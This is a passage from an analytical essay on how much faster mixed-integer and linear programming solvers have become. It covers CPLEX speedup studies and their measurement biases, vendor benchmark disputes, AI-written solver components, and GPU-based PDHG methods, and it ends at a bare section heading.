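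Pseudo-cost branching, an idea from the 1970s, avoids trial LPs by estimating each variable's effect from earlier splits. It has no earlier splits to use near the root, where the choice matters most. Reliability branching, introduced in 2005, therefore uses strong branching until there have been enough splits to estimate from. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch consider it a major step forward. They also report that a more obvious rule, splitting on the variable closest to halfway between two whole numbers, works no better than choosing at random.

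### Direct comparisons of CPLEX versions

Koch and colleagues summarize three studies that compared an early version of CPLEX directly with a later one. Besides Lodi's, these are a study by Bixby and four colleagues, who ran versions 5.0 and 8.0 on 758 instances, and one by Achterberg and Wunderling, who compared version 8.0 with 12.5 on 2,928. The last column converts each factor to a constant yearly rate:

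| Study | Period | Speedup | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lodi | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 30% |
| Bixby and four colleagues | 1997–2002 | about 12 | 64% |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | 2002–2012 | 4.71 | 17% |

Time limits make these factors too low. In Lodi's comparison, the old version solved 15.0% of the instances and the new one 67.1%, so it is unknown how long the old version would have taken on most of them. In Achterberg and Wunderling's comparison, the old version ran out of time on 732 models and the new one on 87.

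Speedups were much larger on hard instances than on average. Achterberg and Wunderling found a speedup of up to 78.6 times on hard models. In the study covering 1997 to 2002, instances that had taken the old version more than 27 hours were solved 528 times faster on average.

Some of that factor of 528 probably comes from how the researchers selected the instances. Suppose two equally good solvers each take either 10 or 1,000 seconds on an instance, with equal probability. If we keep only the instances on which the first took 1,000 seconds, the second will take 10 seconds on about half of them, so it will look ten times faster by the geometric mean. Real solvers do vary in this way, but the selection effect would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 528. The arithmetic of search trees is also a separate reason to expect large gains on hard instances.

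The yearly speedup fell from 64% in the second study to 17% in the third. The drop partly reflects one exceptional release in 1998, and the two studies used different instances, so these figures alone don't show a steady decline.

All three studies cover a single product. *MIPLIB 2010* provides a broader check. In 2003, researchers assembled a library of 60 instances, and a leading solver could finish 22 of them within an hour on an ordinary PC. By the end of 2010, that number had risen to 41, and the number that nobody had solved by any method had fallen from 35 to 4. These counts include gains from faster computers.

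### Where the factor of 30,000 comes from

The claim that MIP software became about 30,000 times faster between 1991 and 2007 (or 2008, on some of Bixby's slides) comes from his test of twelve CPLEX releases. The exact figure is 29,530. He started with a library of 2,791 models and removed 559 that were easy, 348 near-duplicates and 22 whose LPs were too hard. Leaving out easy models raises the average speedup, but it also makes the test more relevant to users who have to wait for their solver.

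Bixby then compared each release with the next. For each pair, he kept the models that at least one of the two releases had solved, and counted a failure by the other as 30,000 seconds. He took the geometric mean of the ratios of their solution times, then multiplied the eleven means together.

If every release had solved every model, this would give the same answer as comparing the first release directly with the last, because the intermediate times would cancel out. They do not cancel when the set of models changes from one pair to the next. Take three invented releases and two models, with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

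| Model | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Q | unsolved | unsolved | 100 s |

Only P counts in the first comparison, and the speedup is 100. In the second comparison, P has a ratio of 1 and Q a ratio of 10,000/100 = 100, so the geometric mean is 10. The product of the two speedups is 1,000. Comparing releases 1 and 3 directly gives a ratio of 100 on both models, so the speedup is 100.

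The more accurate answer depends on how long release 1 would have taken to solve Q. If it would have finished just after the limit, the direct answer of 100 is right. If it would have needed a million seconds, or about 12 days, the chained answer of 1,000 is right, and if it would have needed longer, even 1,000 is too low. Chaining in effect assumes that release 2 sped up Q as much as it sped up P, although neither release solved Q.

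Bixby's factor of 29,530 is therefore an extrapolation, and he calls it "projected". A direct test with his limit of 30,000 seconds could not have confirmed it, because a model can show a speedup that large only if the new release solves it in about one second, and almost every model would have to do so. Lodi's 67.9 is a cautious lower estimate for the models tested. The true average may be far above it, but measuring it would require running the 1991 version for months or years on each hard model.

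*MIPLIB 2010* extends the series to CPLEX 12.2 and gives a speedup of 55,000, or about 100 million in 20 years with faster hardware included. Bixby, who by then had co-founded the rival company Gurobi, continued the series with Gurobi's solver because its first version, from 2009, was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0.

Bixby's figures for the improvement from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 show how unstable such factors are. He reported a factor of 16.2 in 2012, 12.8 in slides from 2015 and 9.3 in slides from 2017. The software had not changed, so the difference probably comes from the test models or the machines. Multiplying the three factors by 29,530 gives totals of about 478,000, 378,000 and 275,000.

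### The release of 1998

Most steps in Bixby's chain are fairly small, but three are much larger. Version 2.1 was about 3.1 times faster than 1.2, version 3.0 nearly 5.5 times faster than 2.1, and version 6.5, from 1998, more than 10 times faster than 6.0. Together these three steps multiply to about 170. The other eight must also multiply to about 170, an average of 1.9 each. Bixby attributes the jump in version 3.0 to the dual simplex method, which had matured by 1994, so this gain came from LP research.

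The jump in version 6.5 came from a systematic effort to implement decades of published theory. Bixby's chart labels it "Mined Theoretical Backlog". The first commercially used branch-and-bound code dates from the mid-1960s. It ran on a machine that stored its data on tape, so it had to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another. The codes of the 1970s used better rules for choosing nodes and variables, but their basic MIP methods then hardly changed until the late 1990s.

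Researchers had meanwhile gone much further. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson had used cutting planes in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 42 cities. In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg added cuts and presolve to IBM's commercial code, and in 1987 Van Roy and Wolsey did the same with a rival product, SCICONIC. Both teams solved real MIPs that had looked intractable with ordinary branch and bound. But the vendors did not change the generally available versions of their codes.

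Bixby blames the delay partly on the success of the 1970s codes, whose dominance led to stagnation. The codes were also closed systems, which made it hard for researchers to build new methods around them, whereas CPLEX came as a library that other programs could call. People also considered general cuts such as Gomory's useless in practice until Balas and colleagues rediscovered them in the 1990s, according to Koch, Martin and Pfetsch.

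Bixby credits this backlog with essentially all of the tenfold gain, and his account should be taken seriously because his team did the work. But no experiment separates the effect of the old theory from that of the engineering that made it reliable. The developers had to make dozens of techniques work together, with default settings, on unfamiliar models. The evidence that Gomory's cuts were worth using was also only a few years old.

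The delay makes it difficult to relate progress to research effort year by year. Solver speed rose tenfold in 1998, but much of the research behind that gain took place over the previous 30 years. Spread evenly over that time, a tenfold gain is 8% a year. A count of the researchers active in 1998 would miss most of the people whose work produced it.

The effort needed to build a competitive solver also grew. Between 1994 and 1998, Alexander Martin wrote SIP, an academic solver that performed about as well as CPLEX at the time, although it used CPLEX to solve its LPs. By 2012 the software suite around SIP's successor, SCIP, had about 800,000 lines of code. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch concluded that one person could no longer write a state-of-the-art solver as a doctoral thesis.

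### Switching features off

Another way to find out what made solvers faster is to disable one feature of a modern solver and measure how much it slows down. When Bixby and Rothberg switched off presolve at the root, solving became about ten times slower on average. Only disabling cutting planes slowed it more. Version 6.5, which began the new generation of codes, combined nine families of cuts with many small presolve ideas.

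It is tempting to multiply these effects and conclude that cuts and presolve together made solvers more than 100 times faster. Yet the direct comparison of 1997 with 2002 found a factor of about 12 for all improvements combined. The instances differed, and the 1997 version already had some of these features, but the effects would not multiply even in a perfectly controlled test. The workshop shows why:

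| Features in use | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 7 |
| Heuristic only | 3 |
| Cut only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Together the two features reduce the tree by a factor of 7. Removing the cut from the full solver triples the number of nodes, while removing the heuristic changes nothing, so this test gives factors of 3 and 1, for a product of 3. Adding each feature separately to the bare solver gives factors of 7 and 2⅓, for a product of about 16. Neither product equals the actual factor of 7, because the cut and the heuristic eliminate some of the same nodes.

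Features can also depend on each other. If a cut only works after presolve has tightened a constraint, removing either one loses the cut's entire benefit, so removing each in turn counts that benefit twice. Removal experiments are good evidence that a particular solver would perform much worse without cuts or presolve, but they cannot show how much of a historical speedup came from each.

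## Solvers of 2001 against solvers of 2020

The CPLEX studies cover a single product and stop in 2012. To measure the progress of the whole field, Koch and colleagues ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same computer. On instances that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for LP and about 50 times faster for MIP. The old solvers failed on most of the MIP instances, and the measured gain depends heavily on how one counts those failures.

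### The two groups of solvers

For each instance, Koch and colleagues counted only the fastest solver from each period. They call this combination the virtual best solver, because it performs as if someone had known in advance which program would be fastest.

| | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| LP and MIP | CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) | CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 (2020), Xpress 8.11 (2020) |
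| LP only | MOSEK 3.2 (2003) | MOSEK 8.1 (2017), COPT 1.4 (2020) |

A user with a hard problem can try several solvers, so the virtual best is a reasonable measure of what was possible at the time. When the MIPLIB 2010 library came out, at least one of the three leading solvers could finish each instance within an hour, but it took years before any single solver could finish them all in that time.

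The MIP comparison favors the new group, which has three solvers to the old group's two. Each new solver also ran both on one core and on eight, so the new time is the best of six runs. The old solvers could use only one core, so the old time is the best of two. The factor of 50 therefore includes the speedup from using several cores, which Koch, Martin and Pfetsch put at a factor of 3 for an overlapping period. If the same held here, other improvements would account for a factor of about 17, or 15% a year.

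### Measuring the hardware

To isolate the effect of hardware, Koch and colleagues needed code that had not changed in twenty years. CPLEX contains a special version of the simplex method for network problems, such as shipping goods through a road network at the lowest cost. On all 16 test networks, versions 7.0 and 12.10 took exactly the same number of iterations, so they almost certainly run the same algorithm. The old computer was an 870 MHz Pentium III and the new one an Intel Core i7, which also ran the main experiment. Koch and colleagues give these average times:

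| CPLEX version | Computer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | Pentium III | 1,146 s |
| 7.0 | i7, otherwise idle | 55.6 s |
| 12.10 | i7, otherwise idle | 55.8 s |
| 12.10 | i7, all cores busy | 121 s |

The new computer was thus about 20 times faster. Its clock ran at most 5.4 times as fast, so the rest of the speedup must come from other changes, such as faster memory and processors that execute several instructions at once. In a second test, which ran CPLEX's old barrier code on 33 LPs, the speedup averaged 21 and ranged from 16 to nearly 47. When other programs kept all the cores busy, the speedup on the networks fell to about 9, so the speedup from hardware depends on how people use the machine.

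The builds in the two middle rows were made about two decades apart, but their times are almost the same. Koch and colleagues conclude that better compilers had little effect, at least on this code, whose speed depends heavily on memory.

### Choosing instances and a time limit

The MIPs came from three editions of MIPLIB, the field's standard library, released in 2003, 2010 and 2017. Koch and colleagues removed 12 instances that no new solver could solve within six hours, three that caused numerical trouble, and 19 that were too easy to time accurately. That left 339 MIPs. Most of the 60 LPs came from public benchmarks or from MIPs with their whole-number requirements removed, and three were large energy models from the team's own research.

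The team began with a limit of two hours and later extended it to 24, but the old solvers took between two and 24 hours on only 14 instances. An old solver that had not finished after two hours would usually not finish after 24 either, so a computer twelve times faster would rarely have helped it finish within two hours.

### Results

| | LP | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by both generations within 24 hours | 56 | 105 |
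| Algorithmic speedup on those | 9 | 50 |
| Algorithmic speedup per year | 12% | 22% |
| Total speedup, with hardware | 180 | 1,000 |

The speedup varied enormously between instances. On one airline instance, nw04, both generations took about two seconds. On another MIP, the old solvers needed 32 hours on the Pentium III and explored 28,354 nodes, while the new ones finished on the i7 in 2.67 seconds without branching. The total speedup was a factor of 43,725, and hardware explains a factor of only about 20.

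The best outcome for a MIP solver is to solve an instance at the root node, without a tree search. Of the 339 instances, the old solvers did this for two and the new ones for 25. Recent hardware gains speed mainly by adding cores, which let a solver process more nodes at once. Better algorithms partly reduce that benefit because they leave fewer nodes to process.

The new solvers are also more predictable. Koch and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each instance ten times, which leaves the problem mathematically unchanged but can greatly alter the search. On one core, the number of search nodes varied about half as much for the new solvers as for the old.

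For LP, the old codes could solve nearly everything the new ones could, given enough time and memory. The exceptions were very large models, such as one with 29 million variables that no solver could solve in 2008. CPLEX first solved it in 2009, after 139 days in which each iteration took 56 hours. Around 2020, solving it took 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and 2 terabytes of memory. Koch and colleagues say that LP theory advanced little in these two decades, and that a given algorithm in a given solver often became no faster. LP solving sped up because the best available option for each model became faster.

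The largest change was in which MIPs solvers could solve at all. Of the 240 benchmark instances in MIPLIB 2017, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these. They solved 123 of them in under ten minutes, and all three new solvers could solve 105.

The share of instances that only new solvers can handle, 62%, is not an estimate for MIPs in general, because the benchmark set was selected by difficulty. An instance could enter only if at least one solver of the time finished it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. These criteria selected problems near the limit of what solvers could do in 2017, so one would expect solvers from 2001 to struggle with them.

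### How scoring inflates the speedup

It would be convenient to combine the solved and unsolved instances into one speedup. Koch and colleagues show what happens when they try, using MIPLIB 2017. Each figure is the apparent speedup for a given time limit and a given charge for an unsolved instance:

| Time counted for an unsolved instance | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | 37 | 335 |
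| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The largest figure is 220 times the smallest, even though the solvers are the same throughout. This pattern follows from the arithmetic of geometric means. If the old solvers fail on 70% of the instances, a tenfold higher penalty for each failure multiplies their mean time by 10^0.7, or about 5. The figures in the 24-hour column rise by almost exactly that factor from each row to the next. A high enough penalty would produce a speedup of a million.

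The factor of 335 is better justified than the figures below it, because counting unsolved instances only at the time limit cannot overstate the old solvers' time. But the factor still depends on how many instances in the set the old solvers fail to solve.

### Biases in both directions

Some features of the experiment make progress look too large. Developers had spent years tuning the new solvers on MIPLIB 2010 and 2017, which did not exist when the old ones came out. The experiment included only MIPs that the new group could solve, whether or not the old group could. Koch and colleagues also ran every solver with default settings, although tuning by hand would probably have helped the old ones more.

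Other features of the comparison make the speedup look too small. The factor of 50 covers only the 105 instances that the old solvers finished and leaves out the 234 on which they were slowest. Earlier CPLEX studies found the largest speedups on such hard instances. The comparison also counted any time under one second as one second, so an instance that went from 6,000 seconds to a small fraction of a second counts as a speedup of only 6,000.

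These biases affect different claims, so they do not cancel. The figure of 50 is probably somewhat high as a measure of pure algorithmic progress on problems that people could already solve in 2001, but far too low as a measure of what users gained. Koch and colleagues say that their averages considerably underestimate algorithmic progress.

### Smaller ideas, steady releases

Koch and colleagues expected diminishing returns. In their experience, each new algorithmic idea helps fewer instances than the last. Five instances from MIPLIB 2003 remained unsolved, and a run on 103,680 cores improved the best known solution to one of them, t1717, but did not solve it. Still, they wrote that every release brought significant improvements and that solvers were "still going strong".

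Small gains can add up if each release contains enough ideas. *A parallel MIP solver for HiGHS!* (Turner and Wesselmann, 2026) lists a year of changes to HiGHS, a leading open-source solver. None of the nine new techniques improved average performance by more than 3% or affected more than half of the instances, and one affected fewer than 5%. General tuning improved performance by 1% to 4%, and bug fixes reduced it by up to 3%. If these effects simply added up, the year's gain would be between 6% and 22%.

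The figures for other solvers look similar. Gurobi's come from its announcement of version 10.0 and from its pages *Global MINLP Optimality, Plus More Performance Improvements*, *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* and *What's New*. FICO, which owns Xpress, published that solver's figures. The vendors made all these measurements themselves, and Gurobi's latest come from an internal library that outsiders cannot check. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes the SCIP developers' test, which anyone can rerun.

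| Release | Compared with | MIP gain, all models | MIP gain, models over 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi 10.0 (vendor) | 9.5 | 13% | 24% |
| Gurobi 12.0 (vendor) | 11.0 | 13.1% | 18.9% |
| Gurobi 13.0 (vendor) | 12.0 | 8.2% | 15.9% |
| Gurobi 14.0 (vendor) | 13.0 | 26% | – |
| Xpress 9.8 (vendor) | 9.5 | 14% | 24% |
| SCIP 10.0 (developers) | 9.0 | 2% | 8% |

Gurobi's last three releases, about a year apart, together made it 1.54 times faster, or about 16% a year. That is below the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues found for 2001 to 2020, but close to the 15% left after roughly adjusting for extra cores. The late 2026 release brought the largest gain in the table, so these figures show no sign of a recent slowdown.

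Over a longer period, Gurobi's figures do suggest a slowdown. Gurobi reports a 92-fold speedup since version 1.1. Bixby's estimates of the speedup from version 1.0 to 5.0, which was out by 2012, range from 9.3-fold to 16.2-fold. Dividing 92 by these estimates leaves only a 6- to 10-fold speedup for all later releases. The division is crude because the test models changed and a young product has more easy gains available. FICO also advertises a speedup of "up to 5.7x" for Xpress since 2020, but that is a maximum, and the average could be much lower.

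SCIP's developers measured its small gain on 349 MIPs that earlier versions had been able to solve, so the test could hardly record new instances becoming solvable. They ran each MIP with three random seeds, and the number of successful runs rose from 886 to 888. The team also worked on things other than speed, such as a mode that solves MIPs without rounding error and writes a proof that other programs can check.

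Very few people can understand a solver well enough to improve it. Leona Gottwald wrote the HiGHS MIP solver between 2020 and 2022 and then joined FICO. In late 2025, Hall's *What’s new in HiGHS, and thanks to JuMP for its support!* reported that the solver's performance had not improved since, and that the team had no MIP expert left. New funding then paid for another developer, Mark Turner. Hall's *What’s new in HiGHS?* (2026) reports that Turner spent fifteen months enabling the solver to search on several cores, and AMPL's *HiGHS Changelog* lists a first version of this in August 2026. The goal was a 2.5-times speedup, far larger than that from any of the year's other changes, but it comes from using more of the hardware at once.

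### The firms that left the public benchmarks

Users could once check vendors' claims against independent public comparisons of solvers, which Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has run since the late 1990s. Vendors used his results for advertising, and this led to a dispute in 2018. Mittelmann describes it in *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019), a set of slides he later updated. At the 2018 INFORMS conference, Gurobi claimed to be 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress, based on 99 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 instances. Only the full set is a valid benchmark. Gurobi apologized on the last day of the conference, but IBM and FICO asked Mittelmann to remove their solvers, CPLEX and Xpress, from all his benchmarks.

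Gurobi's results later reappeared, until the company withdrew in August 2024. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that Alibaba's MindOpt followed in December. Gurobi argued that many of the test sets were too small and that the organizers lacked the resources to detect over-tuning, especially now that developers can tune solvers with machine learning. The concern is reasonable, but the withdrawal also makes customers more reliant on Gurobi's own figures.

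Mittelmann gives these results for the 240 instances of MIPLIB 2017, with a limit of two hours in 2023:

| Solver | Solved, 2023 | Mean time, 2023 | Solved, early 2026 | Mean time, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 227 | 81.5 s | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| COPT | 212 | 126 s | 219 | 101 s |
| OptVerse | – | – | 210 | 173 s |
| HiGHS | 159 | 720 s | 162 | 743 s |
| SCIP | 137 | 888 s | 136 | 1,003 s |

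Test conditions changed between the two dates, so ratios between solvers in the same year are more useful than direct comparisons of times across years. HiGHS hardly improved in this period and can serve as a rough yardstick. COPT, from the Chinese company Cardinal Operations, went from 5.7 times as fast as HiGHS to 7.4 times, a gain of 29% in a little over two years. Some of that gain may come from a computer that suited COPT better. COPT only began to support MIPs in 2021, according to Huang and colleagues, so a new team can now get close to the leaders within a few years.

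Over-tuning is hard to rule out even when an independent tester runs the benchmarks. Every MIPLIB instance is public, so Mittelmann shuffles the rows and columns before each test. In October 2025 OptVerse, from Huawei, was slightly faster than COPT on one shuffled version. When he shuffled the instances again and reran the test, OptVerse took 1.7 times as long as COPT. Tuning to the first version could explain this, but so could software changes between the two runs.

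A newer benchmark measures how quickly solvers find good solutions, whether or not they prove those solutions optimal. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) defines the score as the average gap to the best known solution over the whole run, so lower is better. The commercial solvers appear only as an anonymous average, which is 0.013. HiGHS scored 0.057, and NVIDIA's cuOpt, which runs heuristics on a graphics processor, scored 0.065. cuOpt found a solution for 225 of the 233 instances, 13 more than HiGHS, but proved optimality for only 57.

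### Solver code written by AI

In 2026 several teams had AI systems write solver components. In *Agentic MIP Research*, Xu, Zhou and Pokutta (2026) used AI agents to write extensions for SCIP. The agents looked for groups of linear constraints that together express a familiar rule, for example that several variables must all take different values. They then wrote code that uses the rule to narrow the range of each variable, tested it on real instances and revised it. A filter rejected ideas that SCIP already contained.

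The new methods solved five more instances from MIPLIB 2017. Xu and colleagues note that a successful new component typically improves a solver by only 3% to 5%, so five instances is a respectable result for one line of work. But the agents had explored the same library while developing their ideas, so the gain on unfamiliar problems may be smaller.

Others have used language models to write the rules that guide the search. In *MILP-Evo* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrites SCIP's rules for branching and choosing cuts, and the system keeps the versions that perform best in actual runs. The branching rules in *LLM4Branch* (2026) outperformed earlier methods that run on ordinary processors, and rules found on small instances also worked on larger ones.

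The clearest wins over commercial software come from narrower problems. In a job shop, each job has to visit a series of machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, asked Claude models to write programs for such problems without using any commercial solver. One of these programs improved the best known schedule for all ten instances in a family with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines. With equal time on the same computer, the schedules compared as follows:

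| Program | Distance above the lower bound |
|---|---|
| Written by the AI agent | 0.0–1.8% |
| Hexaly | 2.4–4.4% |
| IBM's CP Optimizer | 2.6–5.8% |

The agent could exploit the structure of one kind of problem, whereas the commercial products have to handle many. On one group of instances with transport robots, CP Optimizer was still better. A company with a single important scheduling problem might reasonably prefer the specialized program, but its success is weak evidence about how fast general MIP solvers will improve.

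An AI agent has also written an entire competitive solver in a neighboring field, for formulas that combine true/false logic with linear inequalities. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reports that the agent wrote all the code in one month, in about a thousand recorded changes. The tuned solver finished more instances than OpenSMT, the winner of the relevant track in that field's 2026 competition, although OpenSMT ran with its default settings. The model may have seen existing solvers during training, so it could have partly recombined known code, but a month is still very little time for this kind of work.

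## Linear programming on graphics processors

In 2020 no leading linear programming (LP) solver used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. By September 2025, COPT, HiGHS, Gurobi and Xpress all did, according to GAMS (2025). All four had adopted the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), a first-order method that repeatedly takes small steps in a promising direction and never solves a system of equations. Researchers had tried first-order methods on LPs since the 1950s, with little success. PDHG came from image processing, and *Adaptive Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient Methods for Saddle-Point Problems* (2013) noted that it was "not efficient for general linear programming". GPUs have made it efficient, but only for some LPs and some levels of accuracy.

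### Why the older methods gained little from GPUs

A GPU has thousands of simple cores, and groups of them must carry out the same instruction at the same time. *cuPDLP.jl* (Lu and Yang, 2023) used an NVIDIA H100 with 7,296 cores for double-precision arithmetic. The H100 had about 100 times the peak arithmetic speed and 15 times the memory bandwidth of 16 threads on the server processor (CPU) used for comparison.

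Multiplying a matrix by a vector suits a graphics processor because the cores can compute all the entries of the result independently. Simplex and barrier codes instead have to factor very sparse matrices. Eliminating one variable changes the coefficients used in later steps, so much of the work has to happen in sequence. The nonzeros are also irregularly placed, which scatters memory access and leaves some cores idle.

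Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, timed matrix-vector products and matrix factorizations on data from 383 LPs. For matrix-vector products, the GPU's speed advantage grew with the size of the matrix and exceeded 100-fold on some of the larger ones. The gain was much smaller for Cholesky factorization, which barrier solvers use, and a related factorization gained almost nothing on average. Factorization is also limited by memory, because GPUs usually have much less of it than large servers. The average problem took up 4.9 megabytes, but its Cholesky factorization needed another 481 megabytes.

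Even a faster factorization may not help much, because barrier codes also spend a lot of time on other sequential steps. In *Condensed Interior-Point Methods for Scalable Nonlinear Programming on GPUs* (2024), NVIDIA's factorization library was about twice as fast as a CPU code running on eight threads, but its preparatory analysis, part of which runs on the CPU, took four times as long as that of another CPU code. MIP solvers have an additional problem. Huang and colleagues report that Gurobi pointed out in 2023 that each node of the search tree may need different computations, while a GPU works best when all its cores do the same thing.

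### How the method works

PDHG keeps a plan and a list of prices, one for each constraint, and adjusts them in turn. If a product earns more than the resources it uses are worth at current prices, the method increases that product's quantity. If the plan uses more of a resource than is available, the method raises that resource's price.

Take an LP that maximizes cᵀu subject to Au ≤ b and u ≥ 0, where u is the list of quantities. With p for the list of prices, the two update formulas are:

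u_new = max(0, u + τ(c − Aᵀp))
p_new = max(0, p + σ(A(2u_new − u) − b))

The step sizes τ and σ must be small enough for the method to converge, and 0.1 works for both in the workshop example. Suppose the method starts with 2 desks, 3 wardrobes and resource prices of zero. Since resources are free, a desk is worth its full profit of 5 and a wardrobe its full profit of 8. With a step size of 0.1, the quantities rise by 0.5 and 0.8, to 2.5 desks and 3.8 wardrobes.

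The second formula extrapolates further in the same direction, to 3 desks and 4.6 wardrobes. That plan would need 7.6 places in the van and 44.2 hours, exceeding the limits by 2.6 places and 16.2 hours, so the prices of a place and an hour rise to 0.26 and 1.62. A desk now uses resources worth 0.26 + 4 × 1.62 = 6.74, more than it earns, so the next iteration reduces the number of desks.

| Iteration | Desks | Wardrobes | Price of a van place | Price of an hour |
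|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.80 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 3.44 | 0.28 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 2.93 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| Optimum | 2.33 | 2.67 | 1 | 1 |

The optimal prices match the last line of the simplex calculation, profit = 33 − s − t, in which each empty van place and each unused hour reduces profit by 1. Looking ahead is essential, and without it the method spirals away from the solution in a one-variable example from Lu and Yang's survey.

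Each PDHG iteration multiplies one vector by A and another by Aᵀ, and the rest is simple arithmetic on separate entries. But PDHG needs many more iterations than the simplex method, which solved the workshop's LP in two. Near the optimum, PDHG with these step sizes circles the solution about once every 170 iterations, and each turn reduces the error by only about 11%. At that rate, each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about 3,400 iterations.

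### What PDLP added

Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Large-Scale Linear Programming using Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient*, turned PDHG into a general LP solver called PDLP. Its most distinctive addition is restarting. If the iterates circle the solution, their average lies close to it, so PDLP restarts from the average whenever doing so appears to make good progress. For the workshop, restarting from the average of one full turn would reduce the error almost 60-fold.

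Preconditioning rescales the rows and columns of A so that its coefficients have similar sizes. The workshop's hours constraint has coefficients of 4 and 7, while its van constraint has coefficients of 1 and 1. One of the two scaling rules that PDLP combines would cut the iterations needed here per digit of accuracy by a factor of about five.

PDLP also adapts its step sizes. The theoretical limit on them is based on the worst possible direction, so it is lower than necessary for most steps. PDLP tries a larger step, checks whether it was safe, and retries with a smaller one if not. A separate setting, the primal weight, changes the ratio of σ to τ so that the plan and the prices approach the solution at similar speeds.

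Applegate and colleagues added these features one at a time and tested each version on 383 LPs from MIPLIB 2017. Each run stopped after 100,000 passes, where a pass is one multiplication by A and one by Aᵀ. The tolerances of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ limit the remaining error relative to the size of the numbers in the problem.

| Version | Solved to 10⁻⁴ | Solved to 10⁻⁸ | Mean passes to 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
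| PDHG | 113 | 48 | 68,589 |
| + restarts | 140 | 101 | 47,301 |
| + preconditioning | 221 | 162 | 25,986 |
| + primal weight | 315 | 223 | 18,273 |
| + adaptive step sizes | 332 | 269 | 10,091 |
| + presolve | 349 | 283 | 9,773 |

The differences between rows depend on the order in which the features were added. Adding restarts to plain PDHG let it solve 53 more instances at the tighter tolerance, but removing them from the finished solver made it solve 86 fewer.

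All this progress was on ordinary CPUs and did not make PDLP competitive on typical models. With one thread each, Gurobi was still faster on most instances. PDLP's advantage was that it needed little memory. In *PDLP* (2025), Applegate, Díaz and colleagues tested a later version on eleven LPs with between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzeros. It solved eight of them within six days, while Gurobi's barrier code solved three and exceeded the one-terabyte memory limit on the others. The comparison is uneven, since PDLP only had to get within 1% of the optimal value and Gurobi's accuracy target was much higher. A version of PDLP that runs on many machines has handled LPs with 92 billion nonzeros, according to *On the Geometry and Refined Rate of Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient* (2023).

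### Results on GPUs

In 2023 Lu and Yang moved PDLP to the H100 and compared it with Gurobi 11.0 on 16 CPU threads. These are the shifted geometric means for 383 LPs, with unsolved instances counted at the time limit:

| Tolerance and presolve | cuPDLP.jl (GPU) | Gurobi barrier (CPU) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴, no presolve | 12.0 s | 14.9 s |
| 10⁻⁴, Gurobi's presolve | 7.4 s | 4.7 s |
| 10⁻⁸, no presolve | 32.4 s | 16.5 s |
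| 10⁻⁸, Gurobi's presolve | 22.1 s | 5.0 s |

The GPU code won only at the loose tolerance and without presolve. Its lead there came from larger LPs. On the 20 with more than 10 million nonzeros, it averaged 111 seconds, compared with 416 for Gurobi. This was still a remarkable result for a research prototype, and solver developers reacted quickly. COPT added a version of the code in February 2024, HiGHS in March and Xpress in April, and Gurobi announced its own plans in October.

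The method kept improving. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) rewrote the solver in C, and *cuPDLPx* (2025) replaced the averaging with a Halpern iteration, which pulls every step slightly back toward the last restart point. *H-PDLP*, from October 2026, compares the newest codes with CPU solvers, again on one H100 against 16 CPU cores. All of them received problems that the same independent presolver had simplified:

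| Solver | 383 MIPLIB LPs | 49 LPs from Mittelmann's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| H-PDLP, GPU, 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 s | 6.7 s |
| cuPDLPx, GPU, 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 s | 7.0 s |
| cuPDLPx, GPU, 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 s | 19.7 s |
| H-PDLP, GPU, 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 s | 22.3 s |
| MOSEK interior point, CPU | 7.9 s | 171.5 s |
| Gurobi barrier, CPU | 8.8 s | 50.4 s |
| PDLP, CPU, 10⁻⁶ | 24.2 s | 275.6 s |

The GPU codes now lead even at 10⁻⁸, but their lead over Gurobi on typical models is smaller than it looks. Gurobi's barrier code left 15 of the 383 LPs unsolved, and each of these counts as at least an hour. Its mean time on the other 368 was about 5 seconds. Gurobi also ran without its own presolve, which had been very effective in 2023.

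Other models suit GPUs less well. *gpuGEM* (2026) used NVIDIA's cuOpt to run PDLP on ten models of metabolism and compared it with Gurobi's barrier code. The GPU was 1.6 to 2.5 times faster on three models. On small models Gurobi could be more than 100 times faster, and PDLP needed up to 4,785 times as many iterations. Gurobi was three to ten times faster on five models larger than the three where the GPU was faster, so a larger model does not always favor the GPU.

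### Accuracy and exact corners

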